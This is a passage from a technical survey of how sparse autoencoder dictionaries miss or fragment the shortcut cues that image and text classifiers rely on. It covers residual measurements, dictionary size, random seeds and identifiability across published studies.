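Researchers' knowledge of the shortcut can influence an experiment even when they don't name it. For each method, the table lists what pointed to the shortcut and what the researchers used to choose the method's settings.

| Method | What pointed to the shortcut | How the researchers chose the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Muting (Ahsan and colleagues) | Labels on 50 to 800 images | Fixed share of 1% of latents |
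| CLIP suppression (Joseph and colleagues) | Labels on the training images | Worst-group accuracy on validation images |
| Reading one image (Kim and colleagues) | A class with a known cue and a photograph that shows it | Fixed number of latents per layer |
| DIAL | The cue's name | The cue's name |
| DIAL+ | Nothing | Automatic search, within ranges that vary by data set |
| Judge told about drains (Fel and colleagues) | A description of the cue, and X-rays balanced with drain labels | Worst-group accuracy on validation images |
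| Judge not told about drains | A list of kinds of cue, and the same balanced X-rays | Worst-group accuracy on validation images |

DIAL+ comes closest to an audit in which the auditor knows nothing about the shortcut. It did as well as the version given the shortcut's name on most of the benchmarks and failed on one. The researchers could tell success from failure only because they had labels for the background. An auditor without those labels would get a list of latents and a set of corrected answers whether or not the method had worked.

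Choosing the settings by worst-group accuracy also helps the method, though less obviously. The strict and relaxed rules of Joseph and colleagues gave 24.6% and 36.6% on Waterbirds. Both rules used the same dictionaries and ranked latents the same way, and they differed only in how they used the group labels to set the threshold. An auditor without group labels could not apply either rule.

### What worst-group accuracy can't show

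Worst-group accuracy can rise even if the classifier relies on the known shortcut as much as before. Suppose a bird classifier's logit is the sum of three terms: +2 for a waterbird or −2 for a landbird, +1 for a water background or −1 for land, and a constant −2. A positive logit means "waterbird". Waterbirds on land get 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier is wrong on all of them and right on everything else. Removing only the constant makes the classifier correct on all four groups. Worst-group accuracy goes from 0% to 100%, but changing the background still moves the logit by 2.

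Projection could have an effect like this if the directions it removes are present in nearly every image. On ISIC, DIAL+ raised worst-group accuracy by 23 points while average accuracy fell from 70.2% to 68.9%. That could mean the model stopped relying on the patches, or that some of its answers moved from "benign" to "malignant". Showing the classifier the same bird on two backgrounds would separate these explanations. The Waterbirds test set that Fel and colleagues built contains such pairs, so one could count how often the answer changes with the background, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues did when they swapped the gender words in biographies.

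A low score is also hard to interpret. In the X-ray experiment, the worst group still scored 56.0% after training on data balanced for drains. The drain no longer predicted the diagnosis in that data, so most of the remaining errors probably have other causes. They could come from the difficulty of the task, the small training set or a different shortcut, but the results for the four groups don't show which.

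Without the hint about drains, the judge also flagged latents for heart monitor wires, text printed on the X-ray and the black strip at the edge of the image. These were all among the 120 latents most associated with the diagnosis, so a classifier could have used them as shortcuts. Fel and colleagues suggest that removing several such cues at once may be why the judge's directions did so well. But they defined their groups by diagnosis and drain alone, so we can't tell from the scores whether the classifier relied on the wires or the text, or whether the penalty stopped it. Testing that would require labeling the X-rays for each cue and finding patients who have only the cue or only the diagnosis.

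## Measurements of what the reconstruction misses

In the planted-shortcut experiments, a classifier's accuracy after ablation depends both on how well the auditor chose the latents and on how much of the shortcut lay outside the dictionary. Researchers have studied the residual directly to learn about what the dictionary misses. Most of this work uses language models with no classifier attached, so it measures how much SAEs leave out in general. Only a few results concern an already identified cue.

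### Three quantities called "unexplained"

Variance unexplained compares the residual with the activation and ignores what the model does next. To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model continue, and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. They often report this as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with the activation wiped out − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the activation wiped out − original loss)

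The loss-recovered score depends on how the activation is removed. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 2.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 12, the SAE recovers 9.6 of the 10 points of added loss, or 96%. If setting it to its average raises the loss to 6, the same SAE recovers 3.6 of 4 points, or 90%. Published studies use both methods.

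The third quantity comes from circuit studies, which trace how much of an output passes through interpretable units and how much through residuals, as SHIFT did for its biography classifier. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected published values in their review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and warn that the values can't be converted into one another. Three of the values below come from Anthropic's reports. The fitted floor comes from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024).

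| Model | Published value | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% unexplained, at each of three dictionary sizes | Activation variance |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 18.6% unexplained, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | Activation variance |
| An 18-layer model | 39% passes through residuals | Paths from input to output, weighted by strength |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three quarters lack a satisfying explanation | Prompts, in the researchers' own judgement |

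Figures like the 39% can depend heavily on the method. That one is for a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate what the model's layers compute. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 63% of the influence passed through residuals. At any single step, however, the two methods were almost equally good, with 80% of the influence avoiding residuals for the cross-layer transcoder and 78% for the per-layer ones. The average path was 2.3 steps long for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. If every step independently avoids the residual with those probabilities, 0.80^2.3 = 60% and 0.78^3.7 = 40% of the influence avoids residuals along the whole path, close to the reported 61% and 37%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from path length.

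### Small components with large effects

A component that holds little of an activation's variance can also have a large effect on the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which researchers split a language model's representation of a concept into a small component, built from 16 directions to which the model's outputs are sensitive, and the remainder. The small component held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same component of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped everything else.

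The report is self-published, uses proprietary models and has no known replication. It also didn't test whether an SAE would reconstruct the small component, so it shows that a small residual could matter a great deal, but not that any SAE's residual matters that much.

An SAE can also use many latents to reconstruct something that has little effect on the model's output. In a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues, also covered in the review, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance at one location in a model. Beyond the first token, replacing the activation's value along that direction had no effect on the output. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for the same direction, so the ordinary SAE could have used the other 591 for something the model uses.

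### What the residual consists of

Engels and colleagues asked whether the residual has any structure. They used published SAEs for three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through the models. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the residual from the activation and tested it on held-out activations.

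The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variation, depending on the SAE, which it could not have done if the residual were noise. A second regression, which predicts only the residual's squared length, explained 70% to 95%. Engels and colleagues conclude that an SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces. Shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to understate every cue, could explain part of the result, since the reconstructions were about 10% too short. But shrinkage alone would make the predicted residual point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

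A shortcut with no latent in the SAE could contribute to the part of the residual that is linearly predictable from the activation. If the shortcut's direction is perpendicular to all the others, the residual contains exactly the activation's component along that direction, which is a linear function of the activation. If the directions overlap, this is only approximately true.

As the dictionaries grew, the predictable part shrank, which is what one would expect if larger dictionaries were learning missing cues. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as long as the number of active latents did. (In some other layers it fell a little, though there were few SAEs to compare.) Engels and colleagues fitted the total unexplained share for Gemma 2 9B as

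unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (dictionary size)^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for about a million and 19% for a billion. No one has trained an SAE with a billion latents on this model, and Shi and colleagues point out that the floor of 0.186 comes from the fitted curve and is not a proven limit.

Several tests suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer cues waiting to be learned:

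- Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the residual. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and a language model's descriptions of its latents were about five points less accurate.
- They replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each input. The total unexplained share fell by 3% to 5%, but the unpredictable part barely changed.
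- They added each part of the residual back to the reconstruction and let the model continue. Each recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, so the unpredictable part still matters to the model.

The differences in the first test are small, and a regression can only separate the linearly predictable part from the rest, so the rest could still contain cues. Engels and colleagues also found that larger and smaller SAEs reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly, so an auditor who finds inputs with large residuals can't expect a somewhat larger dictionary to fix them.

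This work is from 2024, and SAEs have changed since, but later researchers have mainly questioned its interpretation. Shi and colleagues note that the 15% to 72% figure averages the score over the activation's coordinates, so it may not equal the predictable share of the whole residual. None of the measurements involve a classifier. They show that part of the residual is predictable from directions in the activation and that the residual could contain a shortcut, but not that it does.

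### Errors that do more damage than random ones

Engels and colleagues recount another 2024 result, by Wes Gurnee, on the direction of the errors. He compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. In GPT-2 small, for SAEs trained on the activations passed from layer to layer, substituting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting a random point. The gap remained when he made the substitution at a single token, so it wasn't caused only by errors accumulating over a text. He called the errors pathological.

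Random errors are a weak comparison because they are almost perpendicular to a linear classifier's weight vector w. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random error of length 1 typically moves the classifier's logit by about 1/√768 = 0.036 times the length of w. An error also of length 1, but with a tenth of its length along w, moves the logit by 0.1 times the length of w, nearly three times as much. If an SAE's errors even slightly favour directions the model uses, they will do more damage than random ones.

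Later in 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random error with a step along the difference between two real activations. The SAE's errors were no worse than these steps. So the errors may not be unusually harmful, but they resemble the differences between real inputs. This should give an auditor little reassurance, because the difference between an X-ray with a metal token and one without is also a difference between real inputs. Neither experiment identified what the errors contained.

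### How one direction can hide the rest

In the theory section's invented example, an SAE explained 99.5% of the variance but missed the shortcut. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that real SAEs can explain even more of the variance while missing a third of what most people would want them to explain.

In many transformers, a few tokens have enormous values in a few coordinates. The model uses them to direct its attention, and they can be largely independent of the text. Because variance grows with the square of a value, these tokens put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten language models Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The unexplained share then splits as

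unexplained share = s × (share missed along PC1) + (1 − s) × (share missed everywhere else)

where s is PC1's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, everything outside PC1 holds only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAE rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly and missed 33.0% of the rest, which adds up to 0.0011 × 33% = 0.04% unexplained. It therefore reported 99.96% of variance explained, understating the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890. Across the models, comparable SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

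The dominant direction also takes up active latents. The TopK SAEs had 64 latents active on each token. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive values pointed partly along PC1.

Delisle and Tan propose a correction called bypass, in which they subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back when they insert the reconstruction into the model. At the same number of active latents, bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The reconstruction degraded the model's predictions by up to 44% less than without bypass. For a linear classifier, the bypassed component would add a term to the logit equal to its size times the classifier's weight along PC1. An auditor could check this term like any latent.

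Bypass makes the reported figure less misleading, but the dictionary is still incomplete. A one-third reduction from 33.0% still leaves about 22% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In DINOv2-base, an image model of the kind used in shortcut experiments, the SAE missed 1.3% of the total variance and 34.3% of the variance outside PC1. Bypass lowered the second figure only to 33.3%.

Whether a downloaded dictionary has this problem depends largely on how its developers treated the massive values. For several published collections, Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained share outside PC1 by the overall unexplained share. The typical ratio was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 when they left out the 0.8% of activations with extreme values, which its developers had also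 excluded from training. An auditor can calculate this ratio for any SAE with only a sample of activations and no labels.

A large reconstruction error outside PC1 doesn't show that the reconstruction is missing a shortcut, because the classifier might ignore everything in that error. But when this error is large, a variance explained of 99.96% isn't much reason to think the classifier ignores it.

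### Cues that are missing although the residual is small

With synthetic data, researchers can check whether an SAE has learned particular cues because they create the cues themselves. They choose a set of directions, decide how often each appears, add up the active ones and train an SAE on the sums. They then compare the SAE's dictionary with the directions they chose.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types of SAE in this way. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with its direction. According to Shi and colleagues, the features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and the dictionary also had 3,200 latents, so its size alone can't explain the failure. Some features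 appeared much more often than others, and nearly all the recovered ones were among the most frequent.

In a version where every cue was equally common, two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 cue directions had a matching latent. Three equally common cues can't account for two thirds of the variance, so the SAEs must have rebuilt the other cues from latents that match none of them. This is easy to do approximately with 3,200 latents in only 100 dimensions. Most of what an auditor would want to find was therefore spread across latents inside the reconstruction, and checking the residual would not have revealed it.

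The recovery rate depends heavily on the set-up. In the equal-frequency version, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the random directions also lack the correlations and hierarchies of real data. The 7% to 9% rate is not an estimate of an audit's recall, because the shortcuts a classifier relies on may be more common than most cues.

In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated or nested, and feature frequencies fall off steeply. They also found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents. An SAE with an unusually flexible encoder, which picks its latents one after another, reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between true directions, without learning the directions. In related theoretical work presented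 at a 2026 conference, Zhang, Wang and Wang showed that standard SAEs generally shrink or lose true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also uses the synthetic data to test the spurious correlation removal score that Karvonen and colleagues introduced. It compares 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data with an artificial one built from 4,096 of the true directions and their exact strengths. The artificial dictionary was incomplete but its features were exact, and the score still ranked it below 11 of the trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has separated the right cues.

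A dictionary may contain the right direction and still leave the cue in the residual. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 toy experiment in which Bal examined 22 features whose directions the SAE had learned almost exactly. In a well-trained SAE, the latents for two of these features never fired when the feature was present, and in a degraded SAE this happened for up to 17. An auditor who read the list of directions would think all 22 were covered.

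Board games allow a test on a trained network because the position on the board is always known. In a 2024 study of a chess model, also led by Karvonen, linear probes scored 0.98 at reading properties of the board from the activations, while the best single latents scored 0.48. At rebuilding the whole board, combined latents scored 0.85 and probes again scored 0.98. Information that a linear classifier could use was often spread over several latents, and some of it was hard to recover even by combining them.

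### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that probes trained on SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts, when tested on prompts unlike the training data. The team said that linear probes work very well and take little compute. Partly because of this result, it gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

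*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* describes testing probes on prompts that used new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The team had hoped that a probe limited to a few interpretable latents would be less likely to pick up minor spurious correlations in the training prompts than an ordinary probe, which can use the whole activation. But the ordinary probes were nearly perfect. In this case, restricting a classifier to a dictionary's latents did not protect it from shortcuts better than leaving it unrestricted.

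The result doesn't show where the signal for harmful intent was lost. Some of it may have been in the residual. It could also have been in the reconstruction, but spread over more latents than the probe used, or in latents that failed to fire on unfamiliar prompts. Training an ordinary probe on the reconstruction would help to distinguish these cases. If it matched the probe on the full activation, the residual would not explain the loss. The task was to detect harmful intent, so the experiment demonstrates the loss of a legitimate cue, but a shortcut that an ordinary probe can read could be lost in the same way.

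Kantamneni and Engels (2025) also found that SAE probes performed worse than ordinary baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that study, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to probing performance.

### Recovering cues by specialising the dictionary

If a general dictionary misses cues because they are rare in general text, training on more relevant text should help. *Decoding Dark Matter*, the 2024 paper on specialised SAEs, tested this. The researchers used a few examples from the subject of interest to find similar passages in a large text collection, then continued training a general SAE on those passages. For biographies, they used five examples to retrieve eight million tokens from the Pile.

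This recipe suits an audit because it needs examples of the classifier's inputs but no description of the shortcut. The retrieved passages also come from general text, which presumably mentions male nurses and female professors, so they may help the SAE separate cues that always occur together in the classifier's training data.

On the biographies, the specialised SAEs had 908 latents active above a small threshold, compared with 602 for the general ones. *Decoding Dark Matter* attributes to the additional latents effects previously assigned to the residuals, but it gives no figure for how much. The 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy (from 76.0% to 88.5%) may partly reflect a different way of choosing latents, because the figures for the general SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues got by choosing latents by hand, without gender labels. After retraining the classifier,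 the gap was only half a point (89.0% and 89.5%).

One experiment in the same paper approximates the case where a known shortcut is missing from the dictionary. The researchers cut the general SAEs from 32,768 latents to the first 4,096 and repeated the ablation. The gap between the classifier's accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern and on those that don't equals twice its gender accuracy, minus one.

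| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy | Gap between the two kinds of biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.0 | 54.0 | 8 points |
| Cut to one eighth | 48.6 | 68.2 | 36 points |
| Cut, with the classifier retrained | 57.1 | 68.8 | 38 points |
| Cut, then specialised | 78.8 | 52.2 | 4 points |

With seven eighths of the latents gone, ablation could no longer remove most of the shortcut, and retraining did not help. When the residual was kept, as it is in SHIFT, it absorbed the missing latents' share of the activation and carried gender to the classifier. This is the most direct evidence in this section that an incomplete dictionary can leave a shortcut working. But the researchers removed latents effectively at random with respect to gender. An SAE trained with only 4,096 latents would probably have kept some for "he" and "she", because those words are so common. The experiment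 does not measure how often a dictionary lacks the latents for a shortcut.

### Running the classifier on each part

A direct test would give the classifier only the reconstruction, then only the residual, and check which makes it respond to the shortcut. The test is cleanest with pairs of inputs that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same bird on land and on water, or the same biography with the gender words swapped.

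Let x and x′ be the activations for the two inputs of a pair, with reconstructions x̂ and x̂′ and residuals ε and ε′. If the classifier is linear with weights w, the change in the logit splits exactly:

w·(x − x′) = w·(x̂ − x̂′) + w·(ε − ε′)

Suppose that moving a bird from land to water raises the logit by 4, with 2.5 coming from the reconstruction and 1.5 from the residual. Even if the auditor removed every latent that responds to the background, changing the background would still move the logit by 1.5. If the SAE exaggerates the change and the residual corrects it, the two parts can also have opposite signs, so both numbers are useful, not just the residual's share.

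When later layers aren't linear, feeding them the residual alone is a poor test because the residual is much smaller than a normal activation, and its size alone may make the model behave strangely. A better test combines parts from different images, such as the reconstruction from an image of a bird on land and the residual from an image of the same bird on water. If the classifier's answer changes when only the residual comes from the other image, the shortcut reaches the classifier through the residual.

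Several experiments contain parts of this test, but none includes both runs on a known shortcut. Engels and colleagues inserted the reconstruction alone and then added back each part of the residual, but they measured how well the model predicted text in general. Ahsan and colleagues and Yalavarthi and colleagues discarded the residual in their image experiments, but their results don't separate the effect of discarding it from the effect of removing the shortcut. The truncated dictionary in *Decoding Dark Matter* changed the classifier's dependence on gender, but the paper lists accuracies, not the residual's contribution.

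The paired Waterbirds images of Fel and colleagues would be enough for such a test. With a linear classifier, the calculation takes little more than one pass over the test data. The result would apply only to the shortcut and dictionary tested, so a low share for gendered pronouns would be weak evidence about a rare scanner mark.

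## Measurements of how dictionaries change with size, run and data

A shortcut that sits in one dictionary's residual may have its own latent in another dictionary trained on the same model. An auditor usually works with a single dictionary, trained with one choice of size, random seed and text. The resulting list of suspected shortcuts is good evidence about the classifier only if other reasonable choices would have produced much the same list.

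Two dictionaries can give an auditor different lists of latents even if both rebuild the activations well. With a linear classifier, the contributions of the latents and the residual always add up to the same logit, but each dictionary divides it differently. Suppose a scanner mark adds 4 to the logit. Dictionary A has one latent for the mark that contributes all 4, while dictionary B splits the mark across four latents that contribute 1 each. An auditor who reads only latents that contribute more than 2 will find the mark with A and miss it with B.

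Researchers have mostly compared whole dictionaries latent by latent, rather than comparing the latents an audit would flag as possible shortcuts. Two dictionaries could differ in most of their latents and still both have one for "she", so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about audits.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find a set of latents that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their main material was eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching:

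1. Add one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction and measure the error again.
2. If the error falls, the latent holds information that the smaller SAE lacked. Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent.
3. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the sum now contains it twice. This is a reconstruction latent, and it can take the place of the latents it resembles.

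Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by a rule of thumb. A latent counts as novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the closest direction in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller dictionary did not represent this specific feature well, and a cue missed in this way would never appear on the auditor's list.

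The error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, the largest dictionary size tested, and was still falling at that size.

The other 879 latents in the 1,536-latent SAE resembled latents in the smaller SAE. Some resembled several, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active latents. If the SAE instead has nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active. The sparsity penalty favours this, but then no latent stands for blue alone.

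To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of their dictionaries instead of on activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the latents are partly combinations of simpler parts, but the remaining variation is unexplained.

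A larger dictionary can therefore help an audit by adding a missing cue, but it can also harm the audit by merging a cue with something else. In the biography classifier, for example, a latent for "female nurse" would look to most readers like a legitimate sign of the occupation. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. That works if the task has a score, such as how well a planted shortcut is removed, but an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut has no such score.

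### Latents that fail to fire

A latent's strongest examples show where it fires, but not where it should have fired and didn't. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) measured these misses using the first letter of a word, a concept that can be labelled automatically. The researchers prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word, trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the model's activations, and looked for the matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

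In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. It fires on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it.

Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" and its variants. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the cosine for the main latent, 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of "short", but had no significant effect once the probe's direction was removed from the latent. Latent 1085 was therefore carrying the information that the word starts with S. This is feature absorption,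 which the earlier theory predicts for nested cues.

Feature splitting is milder. In another SAE, one latent fired on words starting with lower-case "l" and another on words starting with capital "L". An auditor would recognise both latents and could ablate them.

The researchers counted an absorption when all the main latents for a letter were off, the probe identified the letter correctly, and one other latent, aligned with the probe, had a clearly dominant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed cue or where the main latent fires weakly. They also measured absorption only up to layer 17, after which the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text and ablating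 the latents at the word has little effect.

Suppose the same thing happens with the coloured patches in the skin photographs. The classifier lowers its malignancy logit by 4 whenever it detects a patch. The dictionary has a "coloured patch" latent that fires on 80 of 100 photographs with patches. In the other 20, the patch is blue, and a "blue patch" latent fires instead, whose direction includes the general patch direction. An auditor sees patches in all of the first latent's strongest examples, names the latent correctly and sets it to zero. This removes the shortcut for 80 photographs, but the logit for the other 20 still drops by 4. The classifier is as likely as before to call a malignant lesion beside a blue patch benign, but the auditor records the shortcut as removed.

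The discovery is still useful because the auditor can now name the cue. They can collect photographs with patches, train a probe on them and test the classifier on all patch colours, without relying on when the latent fires. Projection, which Yalavarthi and colleagues used instead of zeroing, would also catch the part of the cue that the "blue patch" latent carries.

### Whether lost latents come back

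A recent theory gives a more hopeful account of size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one large fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that a dictionary with m latents, trained close to its optimum with a suitable number of active latents, recovers any atom that satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

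Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all but the m most common atoms, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee reaches rarer atoms. The proof requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes appears without the other, so it doesn't cover a shortcut that always accompanies the label in the SAE's training data.

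If indivisible features (atoms) exist, a small dictionary's latents should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors for search. They counted a latent as persistent if every larger SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents were persistent for one model and 69.4% for the other.

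This is compatible with Leask and colleagues' finding of 43% novel latents, because they counted new latents rather than old ones that persisted. The persistent part is also small for an auditor's purposes, at about 3,000 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary. More common latents were more likely to persist, and the theory gives little indication of whether a latent for a rare scanner mark would be among them.

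The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. In the 512-latent SAE, a latent for strings starting with "a" fired on 96% of strings starting with "ab". In the 2,048-latent SAE, the best match for that latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" strings, and a separate latent covered most of the rest. The general latent recovered at larger sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, so splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

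Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, found more absorption in larger SAEs and doubted that any choice of size or sparsity would eliminate it. Their SAEs had at most 65,000 latents and worked on single words inside a language model, while Peng and colleagues studied vectors for whole texts and found the best recovery at 65,000 latents and above. It is still unclear which result applies to a given classifier.

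Even a general latent that fires on all the right inputs can be unsafe to zero. Peng and colleagues note that when one cue always implies another, a dictionary can represent the same activation in several ways. For example, if "woman" and "mother" are both present at strength 1, the dictionary can represent them as "woman" at strength 1.5 plus a "mother" latent whose direction includes −0.5 of "woman". Both latents fire on the right inputs, but zeroing "woman" leaves −0.5 of the "woman" direction, as if the biography were slightly male.

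### The same data with a different seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

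Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 latents per SAE, or more than 100,000 across the nine, which is too many for a person to read. The unmatched share fell slowly with each additional seed, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

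Many of the unmatched latents would be worth an auditor's attention. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on word fragments. A classifier of legal documents could easily use such citations as a shortcut, but whether an auditor saw the latent would have depended on the seed. On average, though, latents shared by more SAEs were easier to describe.

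Overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds than SAEs with the older penalty on latent strength, although Karvonen and colleagues found TopK SAEs better at removing a planted shortcut. Earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 SAEs with the older penalty had found more than 90% of latents shared. An auditor comparing published dictionaries should also check how they were initialised. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

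### The same dictionary with different active latents

Two runs could learn identical directions and still lead to different audits. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same latent strengths on each input. They prove that nearly identical dictionaries don't guarantee nearly identical strengths.

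Two training runs can learn the same directions and still use different latents for the same input. Suppose both runs learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is (1, 1). One encoder can reconstruct it with the first two latents at strength 1 each, and the other with the third alone at strength 1.41. If (1, 0) is the shortcut's direction, an auditor using the second encoder will see the shortcut's latent switched off on this input.

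Nelson and colleagues also prove that the strengths are nearly determined if the reconstruction is accurate, the data are varied enough and the latents that fire on any two inputs are close to perpendicular. They tried to bring real SAEs closer to these conditions with three models. AbsTopK allows negative strengths, iSAE adds a penalty on overlap between latents, and iSAE-ME adds an encoder that works in several steps. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time. The table gives the similarity of the directions after matching, the overlap between the sets of active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) and the spurious correlation removal score.

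| SAE type | Direction similarity, Pythia-160M | Active-latent overlap, Pythia-160M | Active-latent overlap, DINOv2 | Removal score, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| AbsTopK | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| iSAE | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents matched between runs. AbsTopK raised this to about 31 on Pythia-160M, but it and the other two scored lower than the plain TopK SAE on removing a planted shortcut. The researchers suggest that the test favours TopK because its zeros clearly mean that a concept is absent, which is less clear when strengths can be negative.

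On synthetic data made from random directions, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly repeatable, with an overlap above 0.99. On real activations it was the least repeatable of the four, even though its reconstruction was the most accurate. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising it. Another possible explanation is that real activations, unlike the synthetic ones, aren't sums of a few fixed directions.

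### Different training data

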